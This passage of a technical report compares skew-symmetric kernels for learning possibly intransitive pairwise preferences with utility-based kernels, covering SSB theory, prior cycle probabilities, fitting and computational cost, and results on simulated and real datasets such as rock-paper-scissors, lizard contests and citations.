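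Brandl and Brandt (2017) prove in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* that an SSB function represents a preference between lotteries exactly when the preference is continuous, convex and symmetric. Convexity implies that if two lotteries are better than p, so is every mixture of them. Symmetry restricts which mixtures a person can find equally good. Fishburn justified it by saying that the degree to which p is preferred to r should be the exact opposite of the degree to which r is preferred to p, but he wasn't sure whether this was a convention or something experiments could test.

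Transitivity is not among these conditions, and cycles can appear even when the person ranks the prizes consistently. The three documents of Herbrich and colleagues form such a cycle. Each is a lottery whose prizes are the grades 1 to 9. Let A_gh be 1 if grade g is higher than grade h and −1 if it is lower. Then q is 5/9 − 4/9 = 1/9 for A against B, for B against C and for C against A. Brandl and Brandt call this the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. A linear kernel on the nine probabilities can represent this cycle.

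If the preference is also transitive, it has a weighted linear utility. We can write this as

q(p,r) = u(p)w(r) − w(p)u(r),

where u and w are linear and w is positive. Dividing by w(p)w(r) shows that p beats r exactly when u(p)/w(p) is greater than u(r)/w(r), so a ranking exists. But q is not a difference of utilities unless w is constant. To get there, one has to add the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that mixing p and r in equal proportion with the same third lottery never changes which is preferred. K_I can thus represent transitive preferences that break the loop test from the start of this report, as well as cyclic ones.

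SSB utility also has its own learning methods. In *Learning and Optimizing with an SSB Representation of Intransitive Preferences on Sets*, Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and Spanjaard learn an SSB model of preferences between subsets of items from known pairwise preferences. They look for a model with few parameters and as little interaction between items as possible.

### When does the RKHS contain utility differences?

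Chau and colleagues note that a utility difference u(x) − u(y) can be written as u(x)e(y) − e(x)u(y), where e is the constant function 1. This is the weighted linear form with w = 1, and it belongs to the RKHS of K_I if both u and e belong to the RKHS of the base kernel.

The base RKHS must also contain the constants if K_I is to represent a non-constant utility. Suppose q(x,y) = u(x) − u(y) is in the RKHS of K_I and u is not constant. Fixing the second item at y₀ shows that u(x) − u(y₀) is in the base RKHS. Since u is not constant, some item y₁ has a different utility, and u(x) − u(y₁) is in the base RKHS too. The difference between these functions is the non-zero constant u(y₁) − u(y₀), so the base RKHS contains the constants, and hence also u.

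Linear kernels on lotteries pass this test because a lottery's probabilities add up to 1, which makes the constant function linear. The squared-exponential kernel on ℝᵈ fails it because every function in its RKHS vanishes at infinity. With this kernel as the base, the RKHSs of K_I and K_T share only the zero function, so neither contains the other. On a bounded region, K_I can approximate more functions than K_T, and in that sense Chau and colleagues are right that its RKHS is clearly more expressive.

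Adding a constant b > 0 to the base kernel puts the constant functions into the base RKHS and, as before, turns K_I into K_I + bK_T. The RKHS of the new kernel on pairs therefore contains everything K_I could represent, along with the difference between two items' utilities for every utility function in the original base RKHS.

### The prior probability of a cycle

In a Gaussian process, the kernel also determines how probable a cycle is before any data arrive. Richland and Strang (2024), in *Shared-Endpoint Correlations and Hierarchy in Random Flows on Graphs*, proved that no skew-symmetric Gaussian process can be stationary unless it has no randomness. In a stationary process, the covariance between two function values depends only on the difference between the two inputs, so the variance is the same at every input. Since q(x,x) is always 0, its variance is 0, and the variance would have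 to be 0 everywhere. This rules out choosing a neutral prior by joining x and y into one long vector and applying a standard stationary kernel such as the squared exponential.

*On the Local Structure and Approximation Stability of Block Isotropic Gaussian Fields* (Jeong and Strang, 2025) uses a weaker requirement called block stationarity, which implies that the distribution of q stays the same when both items shift by the same amount. K_I is block stationary whenever its base kernel is stationary. With a squared-exponential base scaled so that k(x,x) = 1, the variance of q(x,y) is 1 − k(x,y)², which is near 0 for similar items and near 1 for very different ones.

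To find the probability of a cycle, take three items and suppose that k is 1 between each item and itself and c between any two different items. Each of q(x,y), q(y,z) and q(z,x) has variance 1 − c². The covariance of q(x,y) and q(y,z) is

k(x,y)k(y,z) − k(x,z)k(y,y) = c² − c = −c(1 − c),

and by symmetry the other two covariances are the same. Dividing by the variance gives a correlation of −c/(1 + c).

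A cycle occurs when all three values are positive or all three are negative. For three jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero, the probability that all are positive is 1/8 plus 1/(4π) times the sum of the arcsines of their three correlations, a formula that *On the 100% Rule of Linear Programming* (2026) credits to a 1953 paper by David. Doubling it to include both directions gives

P(cycle) = 1/4 + (3/2π) arcsin(−c/(1 + c)).

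The last column of the table gives the probability that x beats z, given that x beats y and y beats z. Here "beats" refers to the sign of q, not to the result of a single match.

| Similarity c | Correlation | Probability of a cycle | x beats z, given x beats y and y beats z |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | −0.33 | 8.8% | 78% |
| 0.9 | −0.47 | 1.4% | 96% |
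| limit c → 1 | −0.5 | 0% | 100% |

Under K_T the correlation is −1/2 for every c below 1, so a cycle has probability zero. In the row for c = −0.5, the three vectors are 120 degrees apart and every draw is a cycle.

When the items have nothing in common (c = 0), the three comparisons are independent coin tosses, and two of their eight possible outcomes are cycles. With ten unrelated items, all 45 comparisons are independent, and the probability that they agree with some ranking is 10!/2⁴⁵, or about one in ten million. A prior that allows cycles may therefore strongly favour them over rankings until there is enough data to outweigh it.

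### Why similar items rarely form cycles

Under the squared-exponential kernel, c depends on the distance between items. If three items are all two lengthscales apart, the probability of a cycle is 19%. It falls to 6.5% at one lengthscale and 1.7% at half a lengthscale. For close items, halving the distance roughly divides the probability by four.

Cebra and Strang (2022), in *Similarity Suppresses Cyclicity*, give a general explanation that does not depend on Gaussian processes. They ask why most real competitions are mostly transitive when most possible ones are not. If q is smooth, then near any reference item z it is approximately

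q(x,y) ≈ r(x) − r(y) + (x − z)ᵀH(y − z),

where r is a local rating and H is a skew-symmetric matrix of mixed second derivatives. The linear part of q lies entirely in the ratings. Cycles can come only from H, whose term shrinks with the square of the distance from z, while the differences in rating shrink only in proportion to the distance. Similar competitors are therefore nearly transitive. H also has zeros on its diagonal, so cycles at this order require one feature of x to interact with a different feature of y. For items with a single feature, H is zero, and cycles fade even faster as the items become more similar.

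A later paper, *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024), proves that a network has no cycles with probability tending to 1 as the competitors concentrate around z, provided that the slope of the rating at z is not zero. A random q drawn from a squared-exponential prior satisfies this condition with probability 1 at any given z. Jeong and Strang add that, under such a prior, the slope of the rating and the matrix H are independent. We therefore can't infer anything about the size of H from the local slope, but a steep slope makes cycles less likely by outweighing H.

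Rock-paper-scissors gives an example of zero slope. Suppose all players play each move about a third of the time. No move has an advantage against such opponents, so no rating separates the players. A player who plays rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each beats one who favours scissors to the same extent, winning 34% of rounds and losing 33%. The scissors player beats a similar paper player by the same margin, and the paper player beats the rock player by that margin too. Making the players more alike shrinks the margins but does not remove the cycle. If all players play rock about 60% of the time and the other moves about 20% each, those who play more paper and less scissors do better against every opponent in the group, so players who are close to each other can be ranked.

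Cebra and Strang point out that populations that evolve or train against each other may end up at such a flat point, because an equilibrium in the interior of the strategy space has zero slope. A model of skilled players may therefore need to represent cycles even if the players are similar.

### Many features make cycles more likely

Three equally distant items are a special case. Richland and Strang instead average over a population of competitors whose features they assume are normally distributed. They draw a random function U(x,y) of both items and set q = U(x,y) − U(y,x). When U has a squared-exponential covariance, that covariance is a product of one factor for each item, so q has covariance 2K_I. Their results therefore apply directly to the intransitive kernel with a squared-exponential base.

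They measure how transitive the competition is by ρ, the correlation between a random competitor's values of q against two random opponents. It lies between 0 and 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only if q is a difference of utilities. In a large tournament where everyone meets everyone, 1 − 2ρ is approximately the cyclic share of q: the expected fraction of its squared values that even the best-fitting ratings leave unexplained. If there are d independent features, each with a standard deviation of r lengthscales, then

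ρ = [(1 + 2r²)^(−d/2) − ((1 + r²)(1 + 3r²))^(−d/2)] / [1 − (1 + 4r²)^(−d/2)].

The cyclic share, 1 − 2ρ, comes out as follows:

| Number of features | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.1% | 4% | 19% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 16% | 48% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 77% | 99% |

The last column applies to anyone who rescales each feature to have a standard deviation of 1 and leaves the lengthscale at 1. With ten features, ratings are then expected to explain almost nothing under the prior, because random items in ten dimensions are usually far apart and the kernel treats most pairs as unrelated. A longer lengthscale lowers the cyclic share but also makes q vary more slowly.

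Such a prior looks implausible for many applications. Cebra and Strang cite a meta-analysis of 265 elections. In about nine tenths of them, one candidate would beat every other head to head, and most of the exceptions had few voters. Increasing the constant b makes cycles less likely without changing the lengthscale. For three items, adding b to the base kernel has the same effect on the probability of a cycle as raising their similarity from c to (c + b)/(1 + b). With c = 0, the probability falls from 25% to 8.8% when b = 1 and to 1.3% when b = 10. With ten features and r = 1, the cyclic share falls from 99% to 33% when b = 1 and to 5% when b = 10. No choice of b rules out cycles, because the RKHS of K_I + bK_T contains every function in the RKHS of K_I.

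## How is such a model fitted, and what does it cost to compute?

Fitting a model means using comparison results to choose a function q, or a distribution over such functions. Suppose there are n items and m comparisons. Comparison i is between xᵢ and yᵢ, and its label tᵢ is 1 if xᵢ won and −1 if it lost. Let K be the m × m matrix of kernel values between the compared pairs. The three usual fitting methods all work with either K_T or K_I.

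### Regularised least squares

Pahikkala and colleagues set the labels to 2Q − 1, which makes a draw count as 0, and fit q by least squares. With the sum of the errors in place of their average, which only rescales λ, q minimises

Σᵢ (tᵢ − q(xᵢ,yᵢ))² + λ‖q‖².

If a is the list of kernel weights in q, the predictions for the training pairs are Ka and the penalty is λaᵀKa. Setting the derivative to zero leads to the linear system

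(K + λI)a = t,

which has exactly one solution when λ > 0. The win probability is (q + 1)/2, cut off at 0 and 1.

Take again three items with a base kernel of 1 for identical items and 0 for different ones, and let λ = 0.1. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If we list the winner first, all three labels are 1. As before, the K_I matrix is the identity, so each weight is 1/1.1 and the model predicts q = 0.91 for each pair, or a win probability of 95%. Under K_T, the matrix is

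[2, −1, −1; −1, 2, −1; −1, −1, 2].

Each row sums to zero, so K maps the label vector (1, 1, 1) to zero. The weights are 10 each, but the predictions Ka are all 0, which means a tie for every pair. This happens with any base kernel and any λ, because each item wins once and loses once with equal weight, so its contributions to the utility cancel.

The table adds the predictions when we leave out the third result.

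| Results observed | Kernel | q(A,B) | q(B,C) | q(C,A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | K_I | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| All three | K_T | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A beats B, B beats C | K_I | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |
| A beats B, B beats C | K_T | 0.91 | 0.91 | −1.82 |

In the last row, the utility model adds the two differences and predicts that A will beat C. Since 1.82 is above 1, the cut-off turns this into a probability of 100% after only two matches. Least squares also gives no measure of uncertainty, so it outputs zero both in the second row, where three results balance out, and in the third, where there is no relevant result.

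The usual way to choose the penalty λ is cross-validation, which tries several values and keeps the one that best predicts held-out results. This can fail on small, noisy datasets. In *Efficient Regularized Least-Squares Algorithms for Conditional Ranking on Relational Data*, Pahikkala, Airola and colleagues (2012) found that it worked very poorly for 1,000 simulated games of rock-paper-scissors, and fixed λ at 2⁻³⁰, which is practically zero.

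### Logistic regression and Gaussian processes

Kernel logistic regression replaces the squared error with the negative log-probability of each result, log(1 + e^(−tᵢq(xᵢ,yᵢ))), so the logistic function converts q to a probability without a cut-off. *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (Hu, Chau and colleagues, 2022) uses this method with K_I. The weights have no closed-form solution, but Newton's method finds them by solving a series of weighted least-squares problems.

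In the three-item cycle with λ = 0.1, K_I now gives q = 1.18 for each pair, a probability of 76%. K_T again predicts three ties, because its three values must sum to zero and, since the loss is convex, the total loss is then smallest when all three are zero. With only the first two results, K_T gives A a 91% chance against C, compared with 100% under least squares. The output is still a single function q, with no indication of how well the data determine it.

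Gaussian process classification does measure this uncertainty. It multiplies the prior density of q by the probability of each result. The resulting posterior is not Gaussian, so computing with it requires an approximation. Chau and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred at its peak. With the logistic link, finding the peak is the same problem as kernel logistic regression with λ = 1/2. The Gaussian's covariance is (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹, where W is a diagonal matrix with entries p(1 − p) and p is the predicted win probability at the peak.

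For the cycle under K_I, the peak is at q = 0.40 for each pair, and the variance falls from 1 to 0.81. Averaging the win probability over this distribution gives 59%. Under K_T, the peak is at 0, and the variance of each q falls from 2 to 1.14. The prediction for each pair stays at 50%, but the smaller variance means that, under a utility model, the cycle is evidence that the items' utilities are close together.

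Benavoli and Azzimonti use the probit link, under which the posterior is a skew Gaussian process, and they sample from it. In the three-item example we can compute the prediction exactly. Under the probit link, x beats y when q(x,y) plus standard normal noise is positive. Before any data, q(A,B) has variance 1, so the noisy values in two matches between A and B have correlation 1/2. The probability that A wins both is 1/4 + arcsin(1/2)/(2π) = 1/3. Dividing by the 1/2 chance that A wins the first gives A a 2/3 chance of winning the second after winning the first. The logistic link gives a lower figure because its noise has a larger standard deviation, about 1.8.

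A variational approximation instead searches a family of simple distributions for the one that maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the data. The bound contains a sum over comparisons, so a computer can estimate it from a small random batch of them at each step. Chau and colleagues choose the base kernel's lengthscale by maximising such a bound, which avoids a cross-validation search.

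### Training an ordinary classifier on both orders

The cruder baseline mentioned earlier joins x and y into one long vector and trains an ordinary classifier on both orders. Let f(x,y) be the classifier's probability that the first item wins. Seeing both orders encourages f(x,y) and f(y,x) to add to 1 but doesn't force them to. The averaged prediction

P(x,y) = ½ f(x,y) + ½ (1 − f(y,x))

does satisfy P(x,y) + P(y,x) = 1 for every pair, including pairs of new items. If the classifier gives x an 80% chance when x comes first and gives y a 40% chance when y comes first, the average gives x 70% and y 30%. Averaging guarantees nothing about transitivity.

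For some kernel methods, this procedure gives the same function as K_I. Pahikkala, Airola and colleagues proved that least squares with K_I is equivalent to least squares with the product kernel k(x,x′)k(y,y′) when the training set contains both orders of each pair. This holds because swapping the items in every pair and flipping every label leaves the doubled dataset unchanged. The best function is unique, so it is unchanged too and must be skew-symmetric. The two copies of a comparison then have opposite weights, and their product kernels combine into K_I.

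The same argument works for the logistic loss. Viljanen, Airola and Pahikkala (2020) point out in *Generalized vec trick for fast learning of pairwise kernel models* that a squared-exponential kernel on the joined vector is a product of one kernel for each item. A Gaussian process classifier with this kernel, trained on both orders of each pair, therefore has the same posterior peak as one that uses K_I with an equal lengthscale. With the Laplace approximation, the two classifiers predict the same winner for every pair and differ only in the probabilities they assign. Any difference in their accuracy in an experiment must come from the choice of lengthscale or the numerical approximation, not from the set of functions they can learn.

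The argument does not apply to neural networks, where the averaging is necessary because the training problem has many solutions. If a method stores K and solves the system directly, doubling the data quadruples the memory and multiplies the computation by about eight.

### The cost of working with pairs

Solving the linear system directly takes on the order of m³ operations and stores the m² entries of the kernel matrix K. If every pair of n items has been compared, m is n(n − 1)/2. For 1,000 items, m is 499,500 and K takes up about 2 terabytes. Chau and colleagues note that real data are usually much sparser. One of their datasets has 1,000 comparisons among 1,025 items, out of 524,800 possible pairs, and its kernel matrix takes up 8 megabytes.

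A utility model doesn't have this problem, because it has only n unknown utilities however many comparisons there are. Viljanen and colleagues report that multiplying a vector by the K_T matrix takes n² + m operations, compared with m² for a general kernel matrix. Dropping the utility function therefore takes more computation.

If the base kernel has only a few features, the simplest shortcut is to use the features of the pairs directly. The rock-paper-scissors model has three distinct features, so least squares requires solving three equations, regardless of the number of games.

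For other base kernels, the main shortcut relies on conjugate gradients, an iterative way to solve a linear system that needs only products of the matrix with a vector. Put the weights into an n × n table V, adding aᵢ to the entry for (xᵢ,yᵢ) and subtracting it from the entry for (yᵢ,xᵢ). If G is the matrix of base-kernel values among the n items, the values of q for all pairs of items are the entries of

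GVG.

This takes about 2n³ multiplications and never requires K. With 1,000 items and all pairs observed, that is about 125 times fewer multiplications than multiplying by K would take. Pahikkala, Airola and colleagues report that a small number of iterations is enough in practice, although in theory the number can be very large. Stopping early also acts as regularisation.

When every pair has a label, least squares can be solved without iteration. In the basis of G's eigenvectors, with eigenvalues μᵢ, fitting multiplies entry (i,j) of the table of labels by μᵢμⱼ/(μᵢμⱼ + λ). This takes on the order of n³ operations. Pahikkala, Airola and colleagues used closed-form solutions of this kind to train on about 25 million ordered pairs of 5,000 documents, though to predict similarity rather than preference.

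The generalised vec trick, which Antti Airola and Tapio Pahikkala published in 2018, saves computation when the table of results has many gaps, as most do. It computes VG from only the non-zero entries of V, then computes q only for the pairs that occur in the data. For K_I, this takes about 3mn multiplications. One of the datasets that Hu and colleagues use has 60,000 battles between 800 Pokémon. Multiplying by K would take 3.6 billion multiplications, computing all of GVG about 1 billion, and the vec trick 144 million. Memory use falls from 29 gigabytes for K to a few megabytes for each 800 × 800 table. Viljanen and colleagues extended the trick to K_I and other pairwise kernels by writing them as sums of Kronecker products. The trick is exact, and it saves time when each item appears in many comparisons. If most items appear only once or twice, multiplying by K is just as fast.

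Even so, each iteration passes through all the comparisons. In *Scalable Pairwise Kernel Learning with Stochastic Vec Trick*, Karmitsa, Pahikkala and Airola (2026) instead update the weights for one batch of pairs at a time and keep a table of earlier batches' contributions. Without this table, accuracy dropped substantially in their preliminary experiments. They tested the method with the product kernel on data about how strongly drugs bind to proteins, not on preferences.

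These shortcuts also help with Gaussian processes, since each Newton step of the Laplace approximation solves a similar linear system. Computing variances takes more computation because each new pair requires solving another system.

Inducing points are r chosen pairs, with r much smaller than m. They reduce computation because the model describes q only through its values at these pairs and approximates all other values from their covariances with the chosen ones. For a fixed r, the computation needed for a pass through the data then grows in proportion to m. Hu and colleagues use a related method, the Nyström approximation, which builds q from kernels centred on a subset of the training pairs. They combine it with conjugate gradients in the FALKON software library, whose computation they say scales as m√m, and apply it to datasets of up to 95,359 tennis matches.

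The accuracy this loses depends on the base kernel. In the three-item example, where no two pairs are related, using (A,B) and (B,C) as inducing points keeps the prediction for C against A at 0 even if C has beaten A a hundred times. K_T would need only those two pairs, because they determine the third. With K_I, a few inducing points are enough only if the base kernel treats many items as similar.

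### Adding the context of a comparison

The result of a comparison may depend on circumstances that both items share, such as the surface of a tennis court or the identity of the person choosing. Let u describe the context, and let k_U be a kernel that measures the similarity of two contexts. Hu and colleagues, following Chau and colleagues, multiply the two kernels:

K((u,x,y),(u′,x′,y′)) = k_U(u,u′) [k(x,x′)k(y,y′) − k(x,y′)k(y,x′)].

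Swapping x and y flips the sign but does not change u, so q is skew-symmetric within each context. Suppose k_U is 1 for the same surface and 0.5 between clay and grass. With the base kernel and λ from the three-item example, a single win for A over B on clay gives least-squares predictions of 0.91 on clay and 0.45 on grass. The model would learn each surface separately if k_U were 0 between different surfaces, and it would ignore the surface if k_U were always 1.

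K_T can be multiplied by k_U in the same way, which gives each context its own utility function. A might then beat B on clay, B beat C on grass and C beat A on a hard court, even though the players have a consistent ranking on each surface. These results form a cycle if the model leaves out the surface, so known context is worth including before concluding that preferences are intransitive.

Context also makes the computation harder, because the same two players can have a different q in every tournament. A single n × n table of weights is then no longer enough, and the number of distinct comparisons can exceed n(n − 1)/2. The tennis data that Hu and colleagues use cover 4,114 tournaments. Inducing points still work unchanged, because they require only the values of the combined kernel.

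## Does it predict better than a utility model?

K_I predicts much better than K_T in simulations with strong cycles, but worse when the data come from a utility function. On real contests K_I has usually scored higher, but the published comparisons don't rule out explanations other than cycles.

### Simulations with built-in cycles

Pahikkala and colleagues tried both kernels on simulated games of rock-paper-scissors. They drew 100 players for training and 100 for testing, each with their own probabilities for the three moves. To get a player's probabilities, they drew a random number u between 0 and 1 for each move, computed e^(wu), and rescaled the three results to add up to 1. At w = 1 the players mix the moves almost evenly, and at w = 100 most of them play a single move nearly all the time.

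The training data were the results of 1,000 games between random pairs of players, scored 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Both models used least squares with a linear base kernel. They then predicted the true probability of a win, counting a draw as half a win, for all 10,000 ordered pairs of test players. The table gives their mean squared errors and the error of always predicting 50%.

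| | w = 1 | w = 10 | w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K_I | 0.000209 | 0.000445 | 0.000076 |
| K_T | 0.000162 | 0.006804 | 0.131972 |
| Always 50% | 0.000001 | 0.006454 | 0.125460 |

At w = 100, the typical error is about 0.9 percentage points for K_I and 36 for K_T. No utility function explains these games, so the utility model learns only noise and does slightly worse than the constant guess.

This is an easy test for K_I because the true relation is the sum of the model's three features, as in the earlier example. Only three weights have to be estimated from the 1,000 games. The experiment confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold exactly.

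The w = 1 column is more informative. There, players mix the moves almost evenly and still beat each other in cycles, yet K_I has the largest error of the three. The true win probabilities are typically within about 0.1 percentage points of 50%, so the fitted weights mostly reflect noise in the results. Cycles help prediction only if they are large compared with that noise.

The second experiment used a relation that the model cannot represent exactly. It simulated competing species, each with a strong point and a weak point on a circle. Species A beats species B if A's strong point is closer to B's weak point than B's strong point is to A's weak point. Pahikkala and colleagues started with 2,500 random species and ran a million contests between random pairs. After each contest, a slightly altered copy of the winner replaced the loser, and the species gradually formed clusters.

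The models were trained on 1,000 of the last 100,000 meetings and tested on 10,000 others. With a squared-exponential base kernel, K_I predicted 85.0% of the winners and K_T 61.5%. For comparison, if three equally large groups beat each other in a circle, a ranking can correctly predict at most two thirds of the matches between them. The stronger species always wins in this simulation, which makes the cycles easier to learn than in noisy data.

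Hu and colleagues simulated 40,000 matches among 1,000 items in three groups. A different feature decides the winner for each pair of groups, and a fourth feature decides matches within a group. They report the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, while K_I reached 0.98 and K_T reached 0.71.

### Simulations with a single utility function

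Chau and colleagues simulate preferences among 30 items with five features each. Every item belongs to one of L hidden groups. Each pairing of groups has its own random utility function, and the item with the higher value under that function wins. Cycles can occur when L = 2 or L = 5, but not when L = 1, because a single utility function then decides every comparison.

Chau and colleagues trained the models on 70% of the comparisons, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 20 times. They call the Gaussian process with K_T "PGP" and the one with K_I "GPGP". As L increased, K_T's accuracy fell considerably, while K_I's stayed fairly stable. K_T was better when L = 1 and few pairs had been compared.

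When Benavoli and colleagues repeated the simulation, K_T beat K_I for L = 1, and not only on sparse data. They gave each feature its own lengthscale and estimated the noise level, whereas Chau and colleagues used one lengthscale for all features. These differences may explain why the utility model did better in the repeat.

An example in the tutorial by Benavoli and Azzimonti suggests how much accuracy a more flexible model can lose. They simulated a person whose comfort at different temperatures and humidities follows a utility function with three separate peaks. The models learned from 130 comparisons and predicted 60 others, with results averaged over 50 repetitions. A Gaussian process with K_T got 95% right, an ordinary Gaussian process classifier 86% and a small neural network 85%. On pairs whose result followed by transitivity from two training comparisons, K_T was always right and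 the other two were right 94% of the time.

Benavoli and Azzimonti did not test K_I in this example, but they did test an ordinary Gaussian process classifier with a squared-exponential kernel on the joined features of both items, trained on every comparison in both orders. Such a classifier is nearly equivalent to K_I, as explained in the discussion of fitting methods, so its deficit of 9 percentage points is a reasonable guess at the deficit K_I would have had.

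### Lizards, football and citations

Chau and colleagues also compared the models on four real datasets:

- fights between male Cape dwarf chameleons, with physical measurements of each animal
- contests between male flat lizards, also with physical measurements
- American football results for the seasons from 2000 to 2018, with five statistics per team, fitted one season at a time
- citations between computer science papers, where a paper "beats" the papers it cites and its features are 128 numbers that summarise the words in its title and abstract

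They again used 20 random splits, with 70% of the data for training. The last two columns of the table show results for ordinary classifiers trained on both orders of each pair. An asterisk marks results significantly worse than those of K_I.

| Dataset | Items | Pairs compared | K_I | K_T | Gaussian process, both orders | Logistic regression, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleons | 35 | 104 | 78% | 51%* | 72%* | 71%* |
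| Flat lizards | 77 | 100 | 83% | 80% | 78%* | 77%* |
| Football | 32 | 213 per season | 59% | 51%* | 58% | 65% |
| Citations | 1,025 | 1,000 | 74% | 66%* | 70%* | 62%* |

K_I scored higher than K_T on all four datasets, though the difference was not significant for flat lizards. Chau and colleagues conclude that inconsistent preferences are common in practice.

The logistic regression results cast doubt on this conclusion. Chau and colleagues present training on both orders as a way to avoid assuming a ranking, which works for flexible classifiers but not for logistic regression. Logistic regression scores a pair with a linear function, a·x + b·y + c. When the training data contain both orders of every pair, the fitted score must change sign if the items swap places. This forces b = −a and c = 0, so the score is a·x − a·y, which is a difference of utilities. Logistic regression is therefore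 a second utility model in this table, and its accuracy fell with that of K_T as L increased in the simulation.

A utility model thus got the best football result, 65%, and the same model beat K_T by 20 percentage points on the chameleons. The utility assumption alone cannot explain why K_T did no better than guessing on these two datasets, since a utility function linear in the same features did much better. A more likely reason is a badly chosen lengthscale or the fixed scale of the base kernel.

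Hu and colleagues also found that K_I predicted better than the utility model, K_T, on nearly the same chameleon data. The AUC was 0.92 for K_I and 0.80 for K_T, so the utility model still did far better than guessing, which would give 0.5. Each of their five runs tested on a tenth of the 106 contests, or about 11, and the standard deviation across runs was 0.07 for both models.

Fitting details can change the results by several percentage points. With equal lengthscales, K_I and the Gaussian process trained on both orders must predict the same winner for every pair, so the differences of 1 to 6 points between them in the table can only come from the lengthscale or the numerical approximation. The 3-point gap between K_I and K_T on the lizards is within this range, and the 8-point gap on the citations is not far outside it.

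The animal datasets are also small. The chameleon test set has only 31 contests, so each contest accounts for about 3 percentage points of accuracy, and the lead of K_I over logistic regression amounts to two contests. Averaging over 20 splits helps less than it seems to, because all of them reuse the same 104 contests. The significance test treats the splits as independent, so it overstates the certainty.

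### Does higher accuracy show that cycles exist?

K_I predicted the direction of citations better than K_T, even though the citation network contains few cycles, if any. Papers mostly cite older papers, so publication date is close to being a utility function that ranks newer papers above older ones.

This is probably because the models are not given the dates and have to infer the direction of a citation from the words. When features leave out part of what determines the result, the best predictions can form a cycle, like the one among the three documents of Herbrich and colleagues, even if the items have a perfect ranking. K_I may therefore be more accurate only because the features are incomplete. A utility model that was given the dates could do very well.

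Chau and colleagues use the average clustering coefficient to indicate how hard each dataset is to rank, rather than counting the cycles in it. The coefficient measures how often two opponents of the same item have also met each other. It doesn't depend on who won, so it is the same whether three items form a perfect ranking or a cycle. If every pair meets, the coefficient is 1, its maximum, even when the better item always wins.

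Football has the highest coefficient of the four datasets, at 0.54, but most of that value reflects how many pairs of teams play each other. A season includes 213 of the 496 possible pairings, or 43%, and a random schedule with as many pairings would have a coefficient of about 0.43.

Hu and colleagues use a different measure, SpecR, which compares the data with a complete ranking in which every pair has met. It runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means the data are easy to rank. Their datasets score between 0.09 and 0.24. A low score can come from cycles, missing comparisons or both, and the chameleon contests cover at most 18% of the possible pairs.

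### Letting people decline to choose

K_T and K_I both need a winner for every comparison. Benavoli and colleagues propose a model called ChoiceGP, in which a person may also answer that neither item is better. Each item has d utilities instead of one, for example one for a laptop's speed and one for its weight, and each utility has its own Gaussian process. The person prefers x to y only if x is better on all of them. To allow for mistakes, the model gives this answer the probability

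P(x ≻ y) = Φ((u₁(x) − u₁(y))/σ) × … × Φ((u_d(x) − u_d(y))/σ),

where Φ is the probit link and σ controls how often the person misjudges small differences. The probability of declining to choose is 1 − P(x ≻ y) − P(y ≻ x).

Suppose d = 2 and σ = 1. If x is ahead by 1 on both utilities, the person has a 71% chance of picking x, a 27% chance of declining and a 2.5% chance of picking y. If x is ahead by 1 on one utility and behind by 1 on the other, the person has a 13% chance of picking each item and a 73% chance of declining. With d = 1, the person never declines, and the model is the usual utility model.

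ChoiceGP and K_I relax the utility assumption in different ways. Mistakes aside, ChoiceGP cannot produce a cycle, because if x is better than y and y is better than z on every utility, then x is also better than z on every utility. It can represent incomparability, which is the other way negative transitivity can fail.

Benavoli and colleagues choose the number of utilities by starting with one and adding more until an estimate of how well the model predicts left-out answers stops improving. ChoiceGP also handles choices from more than two items, where the person keeps every item that no other item beats. On ten simulated problems of this kind, with ten items in each set, it was more accurate than an earlier neural network built on the same idea. Benavoli and colleagues found that the utilities the network learned often did not fit even its training data.

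Benavoli and colleagues then compared ChoiceGP with K_T and K_I. In the simulation with L = 2, which has three utility functions, ChoiceGP was the most accurate. They also used five datasets in which every item has three measured outcomes. In one, the items are 3D printer settings and the outcomes are the roughness, strength and elongation of the printed part. They generated the answers by treating the three outcomes as utilities, so no person made any choices.

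K_T and K_I cannot learn from an answer such as "neither is better", so each pair with such an answer was assigned a winner. One version chose the winner by coin toss, and the other chose the item that was better on two of the three outcomes. The table shows the accuracies.

| Dataset | ChoiceGP | Forced winner | K_T | K_I | Gaussian process, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM (3D printing) | 90% | majority | 84% | 86% | 87% |
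| | | coin toss | 74% | 73% | 74% |
| EDM | 88% | majority | 83% | 80% | 83% |
| | | coin toss | 84% | 82% | 82% |
| Jura | 91% | majority | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| | | coin toss | 84% | 82% | 82% |
| Slump | 91% | majority | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| | | coin toss | 83% | 79% | 79% |
| Vehicle | 93% | majority | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| | | coin toss | 80% | 80% | 80% |

ChoiceGP has the highest accuracy in every case except Slump with the majority rule, where K_T is more accurate. But ChoiceGP's data marked which pairs involved a conflict between the outcomes, while the other models' data gave only a winner. The tasks also differed. ChoiceGP predicts whether there is a conflict, while the others have to predict the forced winner, which is impossible when a coin decides. The answers also came from three utilities combined in exactly the way that ChoiceGP assumes. These results are a good argument for recording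 that someone cannot choose instead of forcing an answer, but not for preferring ChoiceGP when every comparison already has a winner.

K_T and K_I had the same information, so the comparison between them is fair. K_T is ahead in six of the ten rows and K_I in two, with a largest gap of 4 percentage points, even though majority decisions can form cycles. If the rankings of three items under three outcomes are (A, B, C), (B, C, A) and (C, A, B), then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two outcomes to one. Such cycles are rare, however, with a probability of 1 in 18 if the ranking under each of the three outcomes is random. A model that can represent cycles then has little to gain from doing so.

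### How much data does it take?

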